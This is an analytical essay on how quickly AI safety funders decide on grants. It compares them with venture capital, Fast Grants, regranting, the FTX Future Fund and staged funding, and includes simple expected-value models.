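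The figures for AI safety grants are rougher, because they come from funders' targets and applicants' accounts. Foresight Institute, whose *Secure AI Grant* programme awards about $5 million a year, aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. Manifund once waited about five months for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to decide on a $90,000 grant, though it said the usual wait was two to three months. Critics of the large AI safety funders say good projects often wait three to six months.

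Government science funding is slower still. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says a typical US federal science grant takes 9–12 months to review. But the National Science Foundation's RAPID and EAGER programmes can skip outside peer review and usually deliver money in less than a month.

| Type of decision | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Venture deal, all firms | 83 days | Survey average |
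| Venture deal, information technology specialists | 59 days | Survey average |
| Venture deal, healthcare specialists | 98 days | Survey average |
| Foresight Institute grant | Up to 8 weeks after the deadline | Target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grant | 2–3 months, once about 5 | One applicant's account |
| Typical US federal science grant | 9–12 months | Institute for Progress |
| RAPID or EAGER grant | Usually under a month | Institute for Progress |

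The venture average is close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's usual time. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a venture deal includes negotiation over price and a grant applicant may wait weeks for a deadline. Still, a funder that takes five months can't justify the delay by saying it checks more carefully than an investor. One person working full time could do 118 hours of checking in three weeks, so even for a venture investor, much of the 83 days goes to something else.

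Venture firms are much faster at saying no. For every deal they close, they consider about 100 companies but meet the managers of only 28, discuss ten among the partners and formally investigate about five. Grantmakers could copy this with little downside, because applicants refused within a week can look for money elsewhere instead of waiting five months and possibly running out of savings.

Investors also move quickly partly because people they trust refer deals to them. Only 10% of their deals begin with the company's managers approaching them, while nearly 60% come through professional contacts, other investors or companies they have already invested in. But relying on recommendations favours founders who know the right people.

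### Too few people to decide

Julian Hazell (2026), a former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If he includes managers, advisers and people in related jobs, his estimate rises to perhaps 70–90. If the 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers direct $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for $17–33 million on average.

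Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient (lukeprog, 2026) gives similar figures in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, he writes, that money usually sits in an account for another year. His post is a job advertisement, so the figures should be read with some care, but Coefficient does seem to have trouble hiring. It often hires fewer people than planned, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied. According to one outside account, its technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in 2025 for more than $140 million in grants, or about $46 million each.

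A rough calculation suggests why small projects suffer most. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on things other than making grants. If a grantmaker works 2,000 hours a year, that leaves about 1,330 for grants. If each grant took the venture investors' 118 hours, the grantmaker could make 11 a year. Those grants would have to average $2.7 million to total $30 million, while 11 grants of $50,000 would total only $550,000. A large funder that wants to make small grants has to check them much less thoroughly or let somebody else do it.

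Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were probably good enough to fund, or leave them in the queue, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient also closed its general request for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time designing new organisations and finding people to run them.

Several readers doubted that the shortage is as serious as Muehlhauser claims. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organisations that he thinks could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary recommenders need only a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the fund may be doing harm.

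Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants less of its budget to come from Coefficient, and other money is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is in Coefficient's queue, and nobody will get to it soon.

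The first two are good reasons not to give, but the last two describe delays. Those delays also affect organisations that Coefficient already knows well, for which a short renewal form or an automatic increase might help as much as hiring another employee.

The donor Marcus Abramovitch assumed that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and that there are 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if someone created a job for them. This is a fair point about new organisations, which take far more staff time per dollar than applications do, but it is a weaker defence of slow renewals.

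Another reader asked why Coefficient doesn't check less. Hazell answered in June that AI safety grantmakers already seemed less demanding than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression.

### Fast Grants

The best-known experiment in quick giving is Fast Grants, which was set up to pay for research on COVID-19. The economist Tyler Cowen, Stripe's chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020. Cowen and Collison worried that the US National Institutes of Health was moving too slowly. According to Fortune (2023), they raised over $50 million, much of it from technology billionaires.

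Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* describes a form that scientists could complete in 30 minutes or less. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours. They launched about ten days after having the idea and expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 serious ones within a week (RealKM, 2021).

By its eighth day, Fast Grants had made 40 awards worth about $7 million and turned down nearly 4,000 applications, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). It also referred some applicants to other institutions that might fund them. Days later, Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020) reported over 100 grants and $18 million in funding. Fast Grants made more than 260 grants that year.

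The founders later surveyed the recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reports that 32% said the money had sped up their work by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a successful spit test from Yale whose developers couldn't get timely money from their own university.

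The survey is weak evidence of how much difference the grants made. Only around 80 scientists answered, all of them had received money from the funder running the survey, and grantees can easily come to believe that their project would have died without the grant. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out would have been much more convincing, because some of them presumably found money elsewhere. Still, even if only the 32% are right, gaining a few months in the first year of a pandemic was worth a lot.

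Fast Grants could decide in 48 hours partly because applicants' institutions had already done much of the checking. Only lead researchers at academic institutions could apply, and they had to be already working on something that might help within six months. Their institutions had hired them, given them laboratories and taken responsibility for safety and ethics. An AI safety funder could rely on the same checks when an academic needs computing time for a study already under way. Those checks would help much less in judging a newcomer who wants to leave a job and start an organisation.

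The founders also slowed down later. In the first call, they made more than 130 grants under the 48-hour deadline. Several months later, according to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, many of the obvious projects had begun, and it was more often worth taking the time to examine each application closely.

### Giving individuals a budget

Regranting saves time because a regrantor can commit money without a committee, after reading a proposal or talking to the applicant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million by July 2026. The average grant was about $15,000, but many were far smaller. One person received $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo, a grant too small to justify spending 118 hours of a grantmaker's time.

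An early regrant can matter a lot to a new group. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, received its first research money from Manifund's regrantors in 2023, and its founder has said that this money let the group start months earlier.

In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors spent about $2 million on 146 grants, but more than half of the money went to eight projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $135,000 from four. These projects may well have been the best choices, and some regrantors disclosed their connections to the groups they backed. But people who know the same organisations will often fund the same ones, even without a committee.

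Regranting in such small amounts also does little to absorb a large influx of new money. A funder would have to make more than 6,000 grants of $15,000 to give away $100 million. Giving regrantors larger budgets would solve that, but a regrantor with $5 million needs more checking than one with $50,000. And the more people who can each approve grants alone, the more likely it is that one of them will fund something harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

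### Rewarding the first funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a partial solution to funder chicken. Its panels meet in rounds that take months, so it also gives some people, called speculators, a budget for quick grants between rounds. If a panel later decides to support the same project, the fund refills the speculator's budget and may increase it.

Suppose a speculator gives a project $50,000 in January and the panel recommends $300,000 for it in June. The speculator gets the $50,000 back to spend on another project, but would have lost it if the panel had turned the project down. Small donors ordinarily avoid projects that a larger donor will probably fund anyway, whereas a speculator looks for those projects and funds them early.

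Lightcone Commons, a newer funding scheme, plans something similar for projects that can't wait three months for its main process. By default, it appears to repay early funders without enlarging their budgets. That protects them from a loss but gives them less reason to find unusually good projects.

The same idea could work between independent funders. If a small donor gave a group $50,000 and Coefficient later approved $500,000, the first $50,000 of Coefficient's grant could repay the small donor. The group would still receive $500,000 in total, but it would get $50,000 of it months earlier, and the small donor could give the repaid money to another group. This would help most if small funders are faster than large ones and choose at least as well.

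Repayment rewards speculators for predicting what the panel will like. This is nearly the same as finding good projects if the panel has good judgement. But if the panel overlooks some kinds of good project, speculators lose money whenever they fund one, and will soon stop. Repayment may therefore make giving more uniform as well as faster, even though new funders are supposed to add variety.

### Public rounds and standard terms

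In June 2026, a small team led by the software entrepreneur Matt Brooks opened a $1 million grant round on a new website, grantmaking.ai. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 each to projects that aim to reduce extreme risks from AI, enough to fund between 20 and 200 of them. Applications received by 13 July got priority, and three reviewers aimed to decide on every application by 28 July.

The applications are mostly public, so that other donors can find them and experts can comment. The team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which also tests whether they would make good grantmakers. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the team hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well, and admitted that the site could promote bad projects or turn into a popularity contest. One reader suggested that reviewers record their views privately before seeing anyone else's.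 The team considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round. That was probably a mistake, since reviewers' opinions contain more information when they are formed independently.

Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed Theorem, takes 250 to 300 companies at a time, offers each the same $500,000 deal and decides within weeks. Because the process is standard, founders know when to apply and what they will get, and nobody spends a month negotiating the price. An AI safety funder could, for example, offer six months' salary at a fixed rate and a fixed amount for computing, and promise an answer by a set date.

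Reviewing applications in batches delays projects. With a deadline every three months, a project that is ready at a random time waits six weeks on average before anyone reads its application, or six months if there is only one round a year. Batches make it easier to compare applicants, but the funder also needs some way to pay for urgent work between deadlines.

Y Combinator can check companies lightly for reasons that don't carry over to AI safety grants, so funders can copy its standard terms more easily than its tolerance for mistakes. Y Combinator can lose no more than its $500,000 on any company, and other investors soon decide with their own money whether the company deserves more.

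### The FTX Future Fund

The largest experiment in rapid giving for AI safety ended in bankruptcy. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, created the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on long-term risks, including those from AI. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. An open call brought in about 1,700 applications.

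By the end of June, after about four months, the fund's staff counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors had made 168 of them, worth about $31 million in total and about $185,000 on average, which is 12 times Manifund's average. The rest came from the open call and the staff's own choices.

The Future Fund's speed let projects start early and showed that a few staff could distribute a lot of money quickly by letting others decide. It also influenced later funders, including Manifund, which emphasizes moving quickly partly because it watched the Future Fund and Fast Grants. It is much harder to say whether the grants were good, because the fund closed before most of the work could show results. Critics were already worried about hasty, free-spending grants, and the staff accepted that many of these concerns were reasonable and asked for examples of bad grants.

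FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to find other funding, and Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it.

Even grantees who had already received the money couldn't be sure of keeping it, because US bankruptcy law lets creditors recover some payments made before a collapse. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

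A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud at his companies, which careful checks on grant applicants would not have revealed. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that the Future Fund chose its grants too quickly. It is better evidence that promised grants are risky, because a grantee who is approved quickly but paid slowly still depends on the donor's fortune, and Bankman-Fried's disappeared within days. Anyone promised money from Anthropic shares should ask whether the donor has already sold them.

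### When speed is worth the risk

A simple rule can show when a funder should decide now and when it should check first. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Deciding fast gains

pVd/T

and loses

(1 − p)r(c + H).

Here p is the chance that the project is good, V is the value of a good project, and d is the number of months a fast decision saves. T is the number of months in which the work is useful, so starting d months earlier adds d/T of the project's value. r is the share of bad projects that checking would catch, c is the cost of the grant, and H is the harm a bad project does to other people.

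Suppose a project has a 60% chance of being good and, if good, would be worth ten times its cost over 24 months. Checking it would take three months and catch half of bad projects. Deciding now avoids losing those three months, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 × 3/24 = 0.75 times the grant. If a bad project only wastes the money, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 times the grant, and the funder should go ahead. If a bad project also does harm worth ten times the grant, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 11 = 2.2 times the grant, and the funder should check first. The gain and loss are equal when the harm is worth 2.75 times the grant.

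For most small research grants, H is probably close to zero, and three months of checking does more harm than good. A campaign that might turn politicians against AI safety justifies the checking, even if it seems urgent.

The funder can often do better than either choice by calling one well-informed critic and then deciding. Suppose the call would catch four-fifths of the bad projects that a full investigation catches. Skipping the rest of the investigation then lets through only another 10% of the bad projects, so r is 0.1. The loss at H = 10 falls to 0.4 × 0.1 × 11 = 0.44, which is less than the 0.75 gained, so the funder should decide after the call even if the project could do serious harm. But the funder may not think of calling the people who would spot the harm.

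The rule leaves out some benefits of both checking and skipping the check. Checking a proposal can improve it, because grantmakers suggest changes to the plan or the budget, while skipping the check frees hours for the next application. If a proposal spends ten weeks in a queue and two weeks under review, the funder can save most of the time by cutting the queue, without checking any less.

### Short timelines and visible projects

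People who expect very capable AI within a few years have an obvious argument for deciding quickly. Muehlhauser writes that many employees of the leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over all of AI research and development within a year or two. Money that arrives in 2028 may come after the important decisions have been made. Some opportunities have already passed. For example, a donor who gets access to Anthropic shares in spring 2027 can no longer affect what candidates promised in the November 2026 US elections.

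Short timelines mean a smaller T in the rule. If T falls from 24 months to 12 and nothing else changes, the gain from a fast decision doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. But V usually falls too. A research group that produces useful results at a steady rate will produce half as many in 12 months as in 24, so V halves and the gain stays at 0.75. A course that takes 18 months to train a researcher may produce nothing useful in time, however quickly it gets its money.

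Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for speed mainly where a project's total value is fixed and depends on meeting a deadline, as with a test that regulators need before a particular model is released. For other work, they are more a reason to choose different projects than to choose faster. Manifund argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. An earlier start may be that valuable, but the forecast doesn't show it. A company's lead limits how long it can pause for safety work without losing first place, and is little evidence of how much a particular project will have achieved by then.

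The opposite worry is that a lot of money will go quickly to the most visible projects. An overworked grantmaker can judge a polished proposal from a familiar organisation in an afternoon, while an odd idea from an unknown person takes days. Other donors' support makes a project look safer, which attracts more donors. Founders notice this and spend more time on donors and less on the work.

The fast programmes show signs of this bias. The first Fast Grants went to scientists at places such as Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Oxford, and a few well-known groups received a large part of Manifund's recent regrants. These may still have been good choices, since good scientists are more common at good universities and the regrantors had reasons for backing those groups. The bias hardly mattered for Fast Grants, because the aim was to speed up laboratories that could start at once. It matters more in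 AI safety, where part of the aim is to find approaches that the main funders have missed.

Slow funders also favour organisations they already know, because investigating a familiar organisation for longer doesn't bring unfamiliar ones to their attention. A funder worried about overlooking less visible applicants would do better to reserve part of its budget for applicants none of its staff know, and to give them a quick answer too. It could pay for the extra reading time by spending less on renewals for grantees whose work it has followed for years.

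## Paying in stages

A funder that can't judge an unfamiliar applicant from a proposal can pay for a few months of work and judge that instead. Venture investors do this with most companies. They put in enough money for the company to show one thing, perhaps that its technology works or that customers will pay for it, and then decide whether to invest more. Economists call this staged finance. The investor can stop between payments, which is valuable because most of the companies will fail.

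### What the first payment buys

Even good investors can't tell in advance which of their companies will succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the companies' eventual returns. The correlation was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners had already turned down the companies they liked least, so they may be better at spotting bad companies than this number suggests.

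The first payment can be worth making even if the funder still can't tell which projects will succeed. In an example from the same paper, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 on average after subtracting its $110 cost. The experiment is therefore worth running if it costs less than $89, even though nine in ten of the projects that get a good result will still fail.

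The option to stop saves the most money when the later stages cost the most, as in drug development. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates that this option saves about 74% of the cost of committing to a drug from start to finish, because about 93% of drugs fail and late trials make up about 80% of the cost. This estimate is probably too high, because some drugs fail during the late trials and it treats them as if the company had stopped before those trials began.

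Staging also lets investors monitor founders. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with a lot of research and few physical assets. Another explanation for staging, which *The Role of Social Feedback in Financing of Technology Ventures* (2013) attributes to the economist Neher, is that a founder who already has all the money can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts worse terms. Grantmakers own no shares, so that threat matters less to them. Gompers's result is more relevant, because an AI safety group is usually a few researchers with little equipment beyond their laptops.

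### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 60, and otherwise produces nothing. A funder that pays for all of it at once has an expected net return of 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4.

Now suppose that spending the first 1 reveals whether the project will succeed, and the funder pays the other 9 only if it will. The expected value is 0.1 × (60 − 9) − 1 = 4.1. The project's chance of success and its payoff are the same as before, but the funder avoids spending the other 9 in the nine out of ten cases where it would fail.

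Early results are rarely so reliable. Let p be the chance of success and V the value of a success. Let f be the share of doomed projects that look good after the first payment, and m the share of good projects that look bad. The funder continues with probability

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f,

and the expected value is

p(1 − m)V − 9q − 1.

| What the funder does and learns | Chance of making the second payment | Expected value |
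|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 at once | None needed | −4 |
| Pays 1 and learns the result for certain | 10% | 4.1 |
| Pays 1, but 30% of doomed projects look good | 37% | 1.67 |
| Pays 1, and 20% of good projects also look bad | 35% | 0.65 |

These error rates are modest for a judgement about a young organisation, but they remove most of the gain. In the last case, if the share of doomed projects that look good rose from 30% to about 38%, the funder would do better not to start.

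Staging is much less useful for projects that are more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 50%, paying everything at once is worth 20. With the error rates in the last row, a project that looks bad after the first payment still has a 22% chance of success. That chance is worth about 13, more than the 9 still to be paid, so the funder should continue whatever the early result and gains nothing by waiting for it. Stopping after a bad result would reduce the value to about 18.

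### Early results in research, policy and field-building

Experimental research suits staging best, because a small test can expose a failure cheaply. Kerr and colleagues describe a similar case in nuclear power. The startup TerraPower can simulate the inside of its reactor on a supercomputer, when it would once have had to spend several billion dollars building a plant to learn whether the design worked. But a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a far more capable one, which raises f. Theoretical research has a high m, because good work can go years without a visible result.

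Early progress is a poor guide to whether policy work will succeed. Coefficient Giving increased its support for the movement to build more housing after the first activists proved more credible and influential than it had expected. The movement later won New York City's largest zoning reform in 60 years. But Coefficient's largely unsuccessful campaign for pandemic preparedness had also looked promising early on. A funder reviewing either campaign after a year would have had good reason to continue.

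Field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them, produces numbers quickly, but any useful work comes years later. *Arkose is closing*, the farewell post of a field-building organisation, reports calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It says 78% of them felt the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback straight after the call, so the 78% may reflect the views of the keener ones. A funder would also want to know how many would have become involved without the call.

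### Being willing to stop

According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms abandon companies at among the highest rates. Large corporations find it harder to end failing projects because the managers in charge worry about their careers and the company can usually find the money for another year. Venture firms protect themselves against this problem by bringing in, at each round, a new investor who has no past decision to defend.

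A grantmaker resembles the corporate manager in some ways. The person who recommended the first grant often decides on the second, may know the grantee socially, and has no falling share price to cite as a reason to stop. In the last case of the example, the funder should stop 65% of the time. If it continued one in seven of the projects it should stop, out of kindness or embarrassment, the whole gain of 0.65 would disappear.

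My guess is that funders can stop most easily in research, where a project can end without closing the organisation. A policy group can nearly always point to an upcoming vote as a reason to continue. Field-building groups train the people whom funders and their grantees later hire, so ending one can upset much of a small field.

Milestones help if the funder and grantee agree at the start which result would end the funding. They work better for a technical test than for a campaign, because a campaign's goals may have to change when the government changes.

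An exit grant is a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other funding. The Center for AI Safety, which does research, advocacy and field-building, received $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists another $4.03 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) lists an exit grant of $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of operations.

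Exit grants make stopping kinder, and probably more likely, but they cost money. In the example, giving an extra 1 to every project the funder drops would use up the 0.65, unless the money also bought useful work.

### Who pays for the next stage

A good early result is worth little if nobody will pay for the rest of the project. Investors call this danger financing risk. Founders can protect themselves by raising more money at the start, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that this weakens the investor's option to stop. They find that the most innovative companies suffer most, because the choice between stopping and continuing matters most when the outcome is very uncertain.

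Biotech startups have a partial solution. A startup that raises a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5% can sell the drug to a pharmaceutical company, because the company can check the science and a patent protects the result. Clean energy startups have far fewer such buyers, and Kerr and colleagues think this is one reason they attract less venture money than biotech.

AI safety is more like clean energy. An AI company or a government institute might take over a promising technical method, and universities can support some theoretical work. Policy groups that want to stay independent can't take money from the companies they hope to see regulated. Field-building groups depend almost entirely on donors, usually Coefficient.

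In the last case of the example, the second stage is worth 1.65 on average before subtracting the first payment of 1. If the chance that somebody pays for the second stage is below about 61%, the first payment returns less than it costs on average. A small funder should therefore ask who would pay for a project's second year before paying for its first.

A funder's circumstances can change quickly between payments. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles information about the field, reports that Open Philanthropy paused new funding for work on the long-term future in November 2022, after FTX collapsed and the price of Meta shares fell. Projects that had done well could have lost their next payment for reasons unrelated to their work.

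A large amount of new money would have the opposite effect. Startups that first raise money in a boom fail more often than others, but those that succeed are worth more. One explanation is that investors will try stranger ideas when they expect others to fund the next round. If Anthropic's shareholders begin giving in 2027, small experiments will become better bets. Until that money arrives, grantees bear most of the risk that nobody will fund their next stage.

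### How grantmakers already stage their money

AI safety funders already use parts of the venture system. Open Philanthropy has argued for "giving to learn", because a funder sometimes has to show that it will pay for some projects before it can discover what projects are possible. An exploratory grant can be useful even if the project fails, since it may attract better applicants. Unlike a venture investor, the funder can benefit without funding the same group again.

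Coefficient also makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire and grow with confidence. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) mentions a three-year grant of $1.65 million for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin. Multi-year funding suits theoretical work, where a bad first year is weak evidence about the third.

A funder who makes a multi-year grant gives up some of the option to stop, but a three-year commitment can still include a review after the first year. The review is only useful if the grantee believes the funder might act on it, and a grantee who believes that can't fully rely on funding for the second and third years.

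### The cost of short grants

Short grants make hiring difficult. A researcher with a family may turn down a six-month contract that a 23-year-old would accept, and an organisation can't sign a two-year lease with eight months of funding. Its director may spend much of the year looking for the next grant.

Applications also take time away from the work. In the last case of the example, the gain from staging is 6.5% of the project's full cost. If that cost is entirely a year of salaries, the gain is gone once an application and its reports take three and a half weeks of the whole team's time.

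Slow decisions make short grants worse. If a funder takes three months to decide on a renewal, a group with a six-month grant has to apply after three months, when the funder has seen only half of the work it paid for. If the decision takes five months, the group has to apply after one month, when the funder has learned almost nothing and might as well have made a 12-month grant.

The best-known evidence on longer funding comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 who had won early-career prizes and were funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI supports scientists for years at a time, lets them choose their projects and is lenient at the first review. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure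 will not be punished."

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the economists estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. One would expect both results if the scientists were taking more risks.

Nintil, a blog about science and technology, doubts that the effect is so large. The HHMI scientists were already far ahead before their awards, with 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1%. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, a much smaller change than the headline suggests. The career totals seem to include papers from before the award, which would hide some of the effect, so this comparison is also inconclusive. But HHMI looks for exceptional scientists, and statistical adjustments may not account for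 what its judges noticed.

The study also can't show that grant length made the difference, because HHMI scientists had more freedom and gentler reviews too. It is weak evidence about newcomers to AI safety, most of whom have no comparable track record.

HHMI stages its funding by reviewing scientists after a set period. It renews more than 80% of them and gives the rest two years to wind down, while NIH renewal rates start at around 30%. The more useful lesson is probably that a funder should wait to review until the work could reasonably have produced a result. A bad review also shouldn't mean that salaries stop the next month.

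Nintil also discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that favours the venture approach of starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. The model assumes that the projects already exist, whereas real researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing how long the funder will wait. A funder known for stopping early may therefore never see the slow, ambitious proposals. But organisations that can't bring themselves to stop projects also tend to start safer ones.

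I think a reasonable compromise for AI safety is to give an unproven team a first grant of six to twelve months, then fund it for two or three years if it does well. A funder that expects the crucial decisions about AI within two years can't be as patient as HHMI, but it can still decide on renewals well before the money runs out.

### When stopping doesn't limit the damage

The option to stop funding a project limits what a funder spends, but not the harm from work that the first grant has already paid for. For example, a clumsy campaign can turn a politician against AI safety in its first month, and ending its funding afterwards won't undo that.

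Suppose the first payment in the example also has a 5% chance of doing harm worth 20. That lowers the expected value by 1, from 0.65 to −0.35, no matter how quickly the funder stops. A smaller first grant would help only if it also made the harm smaller or less likely. The funder has to vet projects like this before making the first payment.

### When the largest funder refuses

Stopping can also do more damage than the funder intended. With so few alternatives to Coefficient, even a good organisation may have to close when Coefficient stops funding it.

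Over about a year, Arkose applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several minor ones. They gave it little or no feedback, and it closed with little money left. Perhaps the funders judged correctly that its calls weren't worth the cost, but Arkose couldn't tell what it would have needed to change. One commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, which is about a group that advised newcomers to the field, blamed the closure entirely on lack of funding and added that such a group is hard to restart because unpaid people move on. A funder that changes its mind a year later may therefore be too late to revive the group.

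A refusal from Coefficient can also put off other donors who assume it knows best. A reader of *lukeprog's Quick takes* explained that people used to treat a refusal by Open Philanthropy as a judgement about cost-effectiveness, because Good Ventures almost never rejected its recommendations. That inference became less reliable once the relationship between the two organisations changed. A refusal might now reflect the donor's preferences or a grantmaker's lack of time, and other donors can't know the reason unless somebody tells them.

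An organisation can survive losing its largest funder. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists $1 million from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, after the exit grant, though the site marks the record as needing attention. When Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups, it arranged for Kairos, a field-building organisation, to take over most of the AI safety groups. Those groups kept a source of money, but they may now depend on Kairos instead.

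More independent funders would rescue some bad projects along with the good ones. Suppose a second funder in the example reviews every project the first one drops, and makes mistakes at the same rates but independently. The share of good projects that both drop falls from 20% to 4%, but the share of doomed projects that continue rises from 30% to 51%. The expected value drops from 0.65 to about −0.24. The second funder would improve the result if a success were worth more than about 115 instead of 60. A second opinion is therefore most valuable for projects that could be enormous successes. A new donor looking for neglected opportunities could start with those that Coefficient has turned down.

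## Choosing founders and helping them

A donor who reviews the projects that Coefficient has turned down still has to find the good ones. Venture investors face the same task, and some firms have done better at it than others for decades. If those firms recognise good founders, donors could study how they do it, but there is much less to copy if good founders simply come to them first. The firms might also improve their companies by advising them, and a donor could pay for that kind of help.

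### What investors say

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) asked venture capitalists what makes their investments pay off, as well as how long deals take. They report in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* that most investors thought choosing companies, helping them and finding deals all mattered, and that choosing ranked highest of the three.

| Activity | Investors who call it important | Investors who call it most important |
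|---|---|---|
| Choosing companies | 86% | 49% |
| Helping them afterwards | 84% | 27% |
| Finding deals | 65% | 23% |

Their working hours suggest a different order. In an average 55-hour week, they spend 22 hours meeting people and looking for deals, and 18 working with companies they have already backed.

Venture capitalists help mostly with advice and introductions. In the survey, 87% gave strategic guidance, 69% introduced companies to customers, 58% helped find board members and 46% helped hire employees.

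But investors may not be the best judges of what they contribute. The median investor in the survey claimed performance in the top quarter. When asked what had made particular investments succeed, 96% of investors named the team and more than half named luck. They didn't cite their own contributions, even though 84% of them think their help is important.

### Better companies or better help

Companies with experienced investors succeed more often, but this could be because better companies choose experienced investors. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) tries to separate this effect, which it calls sorting, from the investor's influence on the company.

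His model comes from research on college admissions. The best students go to the best colleges, so it is hard to tell how much the colleges teach them. Sørensen gets around this problem by looking at who else is in the market. Of two promising companies in different markets, one might get a veteran investor and the other a near-beginner, only because the second market has no veterans. If the companies' own prospects are the same, any difference in their results comes from the investors.

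Chicago Booth's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* gives figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the study, covering 1,666 investments by 75 venture capitalists between 1982 and 1995. An investor with no experience who chose companies at random would see 15.1% of them go public, compared with 38.9% for an investor with 225 earlier investments. Sorting explained 13.8 points of the difference, and influence, meaning the investor's help, explained the other 10. In the published version, sorting is almost twice as important as influence, so influence may explain closer to a third of the difference than the roughly 40% calculated from these figures.

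These estimates depend on the model being right, and they count only stock-market listings as successes. Sorting also combines two things a donor would want to separate, since an investor can end up with good companies by spotting them or because those companies prefer that investor.

For a donor, sorting is worth much less than influence. Out of 100 companies, the veteran has about 24 more successes than the beginner. Around 14 of these come from having better companies, many of which would have done well with another investor's money. The veteran still profits from those 14, but a donor could claim to have caused only the other ten or so. A donor could also count a good project that no other funder would have backed.

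### Two hours less travel

The best evidence that investors' help works comes from new airline routes. Investors visit companies more often when the journey is easy, and companies do better after an airline opens a direct route between their city and their investor's. The new route makes visiting easier without changing the company itself. The investor chose the company before the route existed, so good picking can't explain the improvement.

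Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, studied 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. For 1,131 pairs of companies and investors, a new airline route shortened the round trip between them by an average of 126 minutes. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance of going public rose by 1.0%, and the chance of a successful exit, meaning either going public or being sold for more than $25 million, rose by 1.4%.

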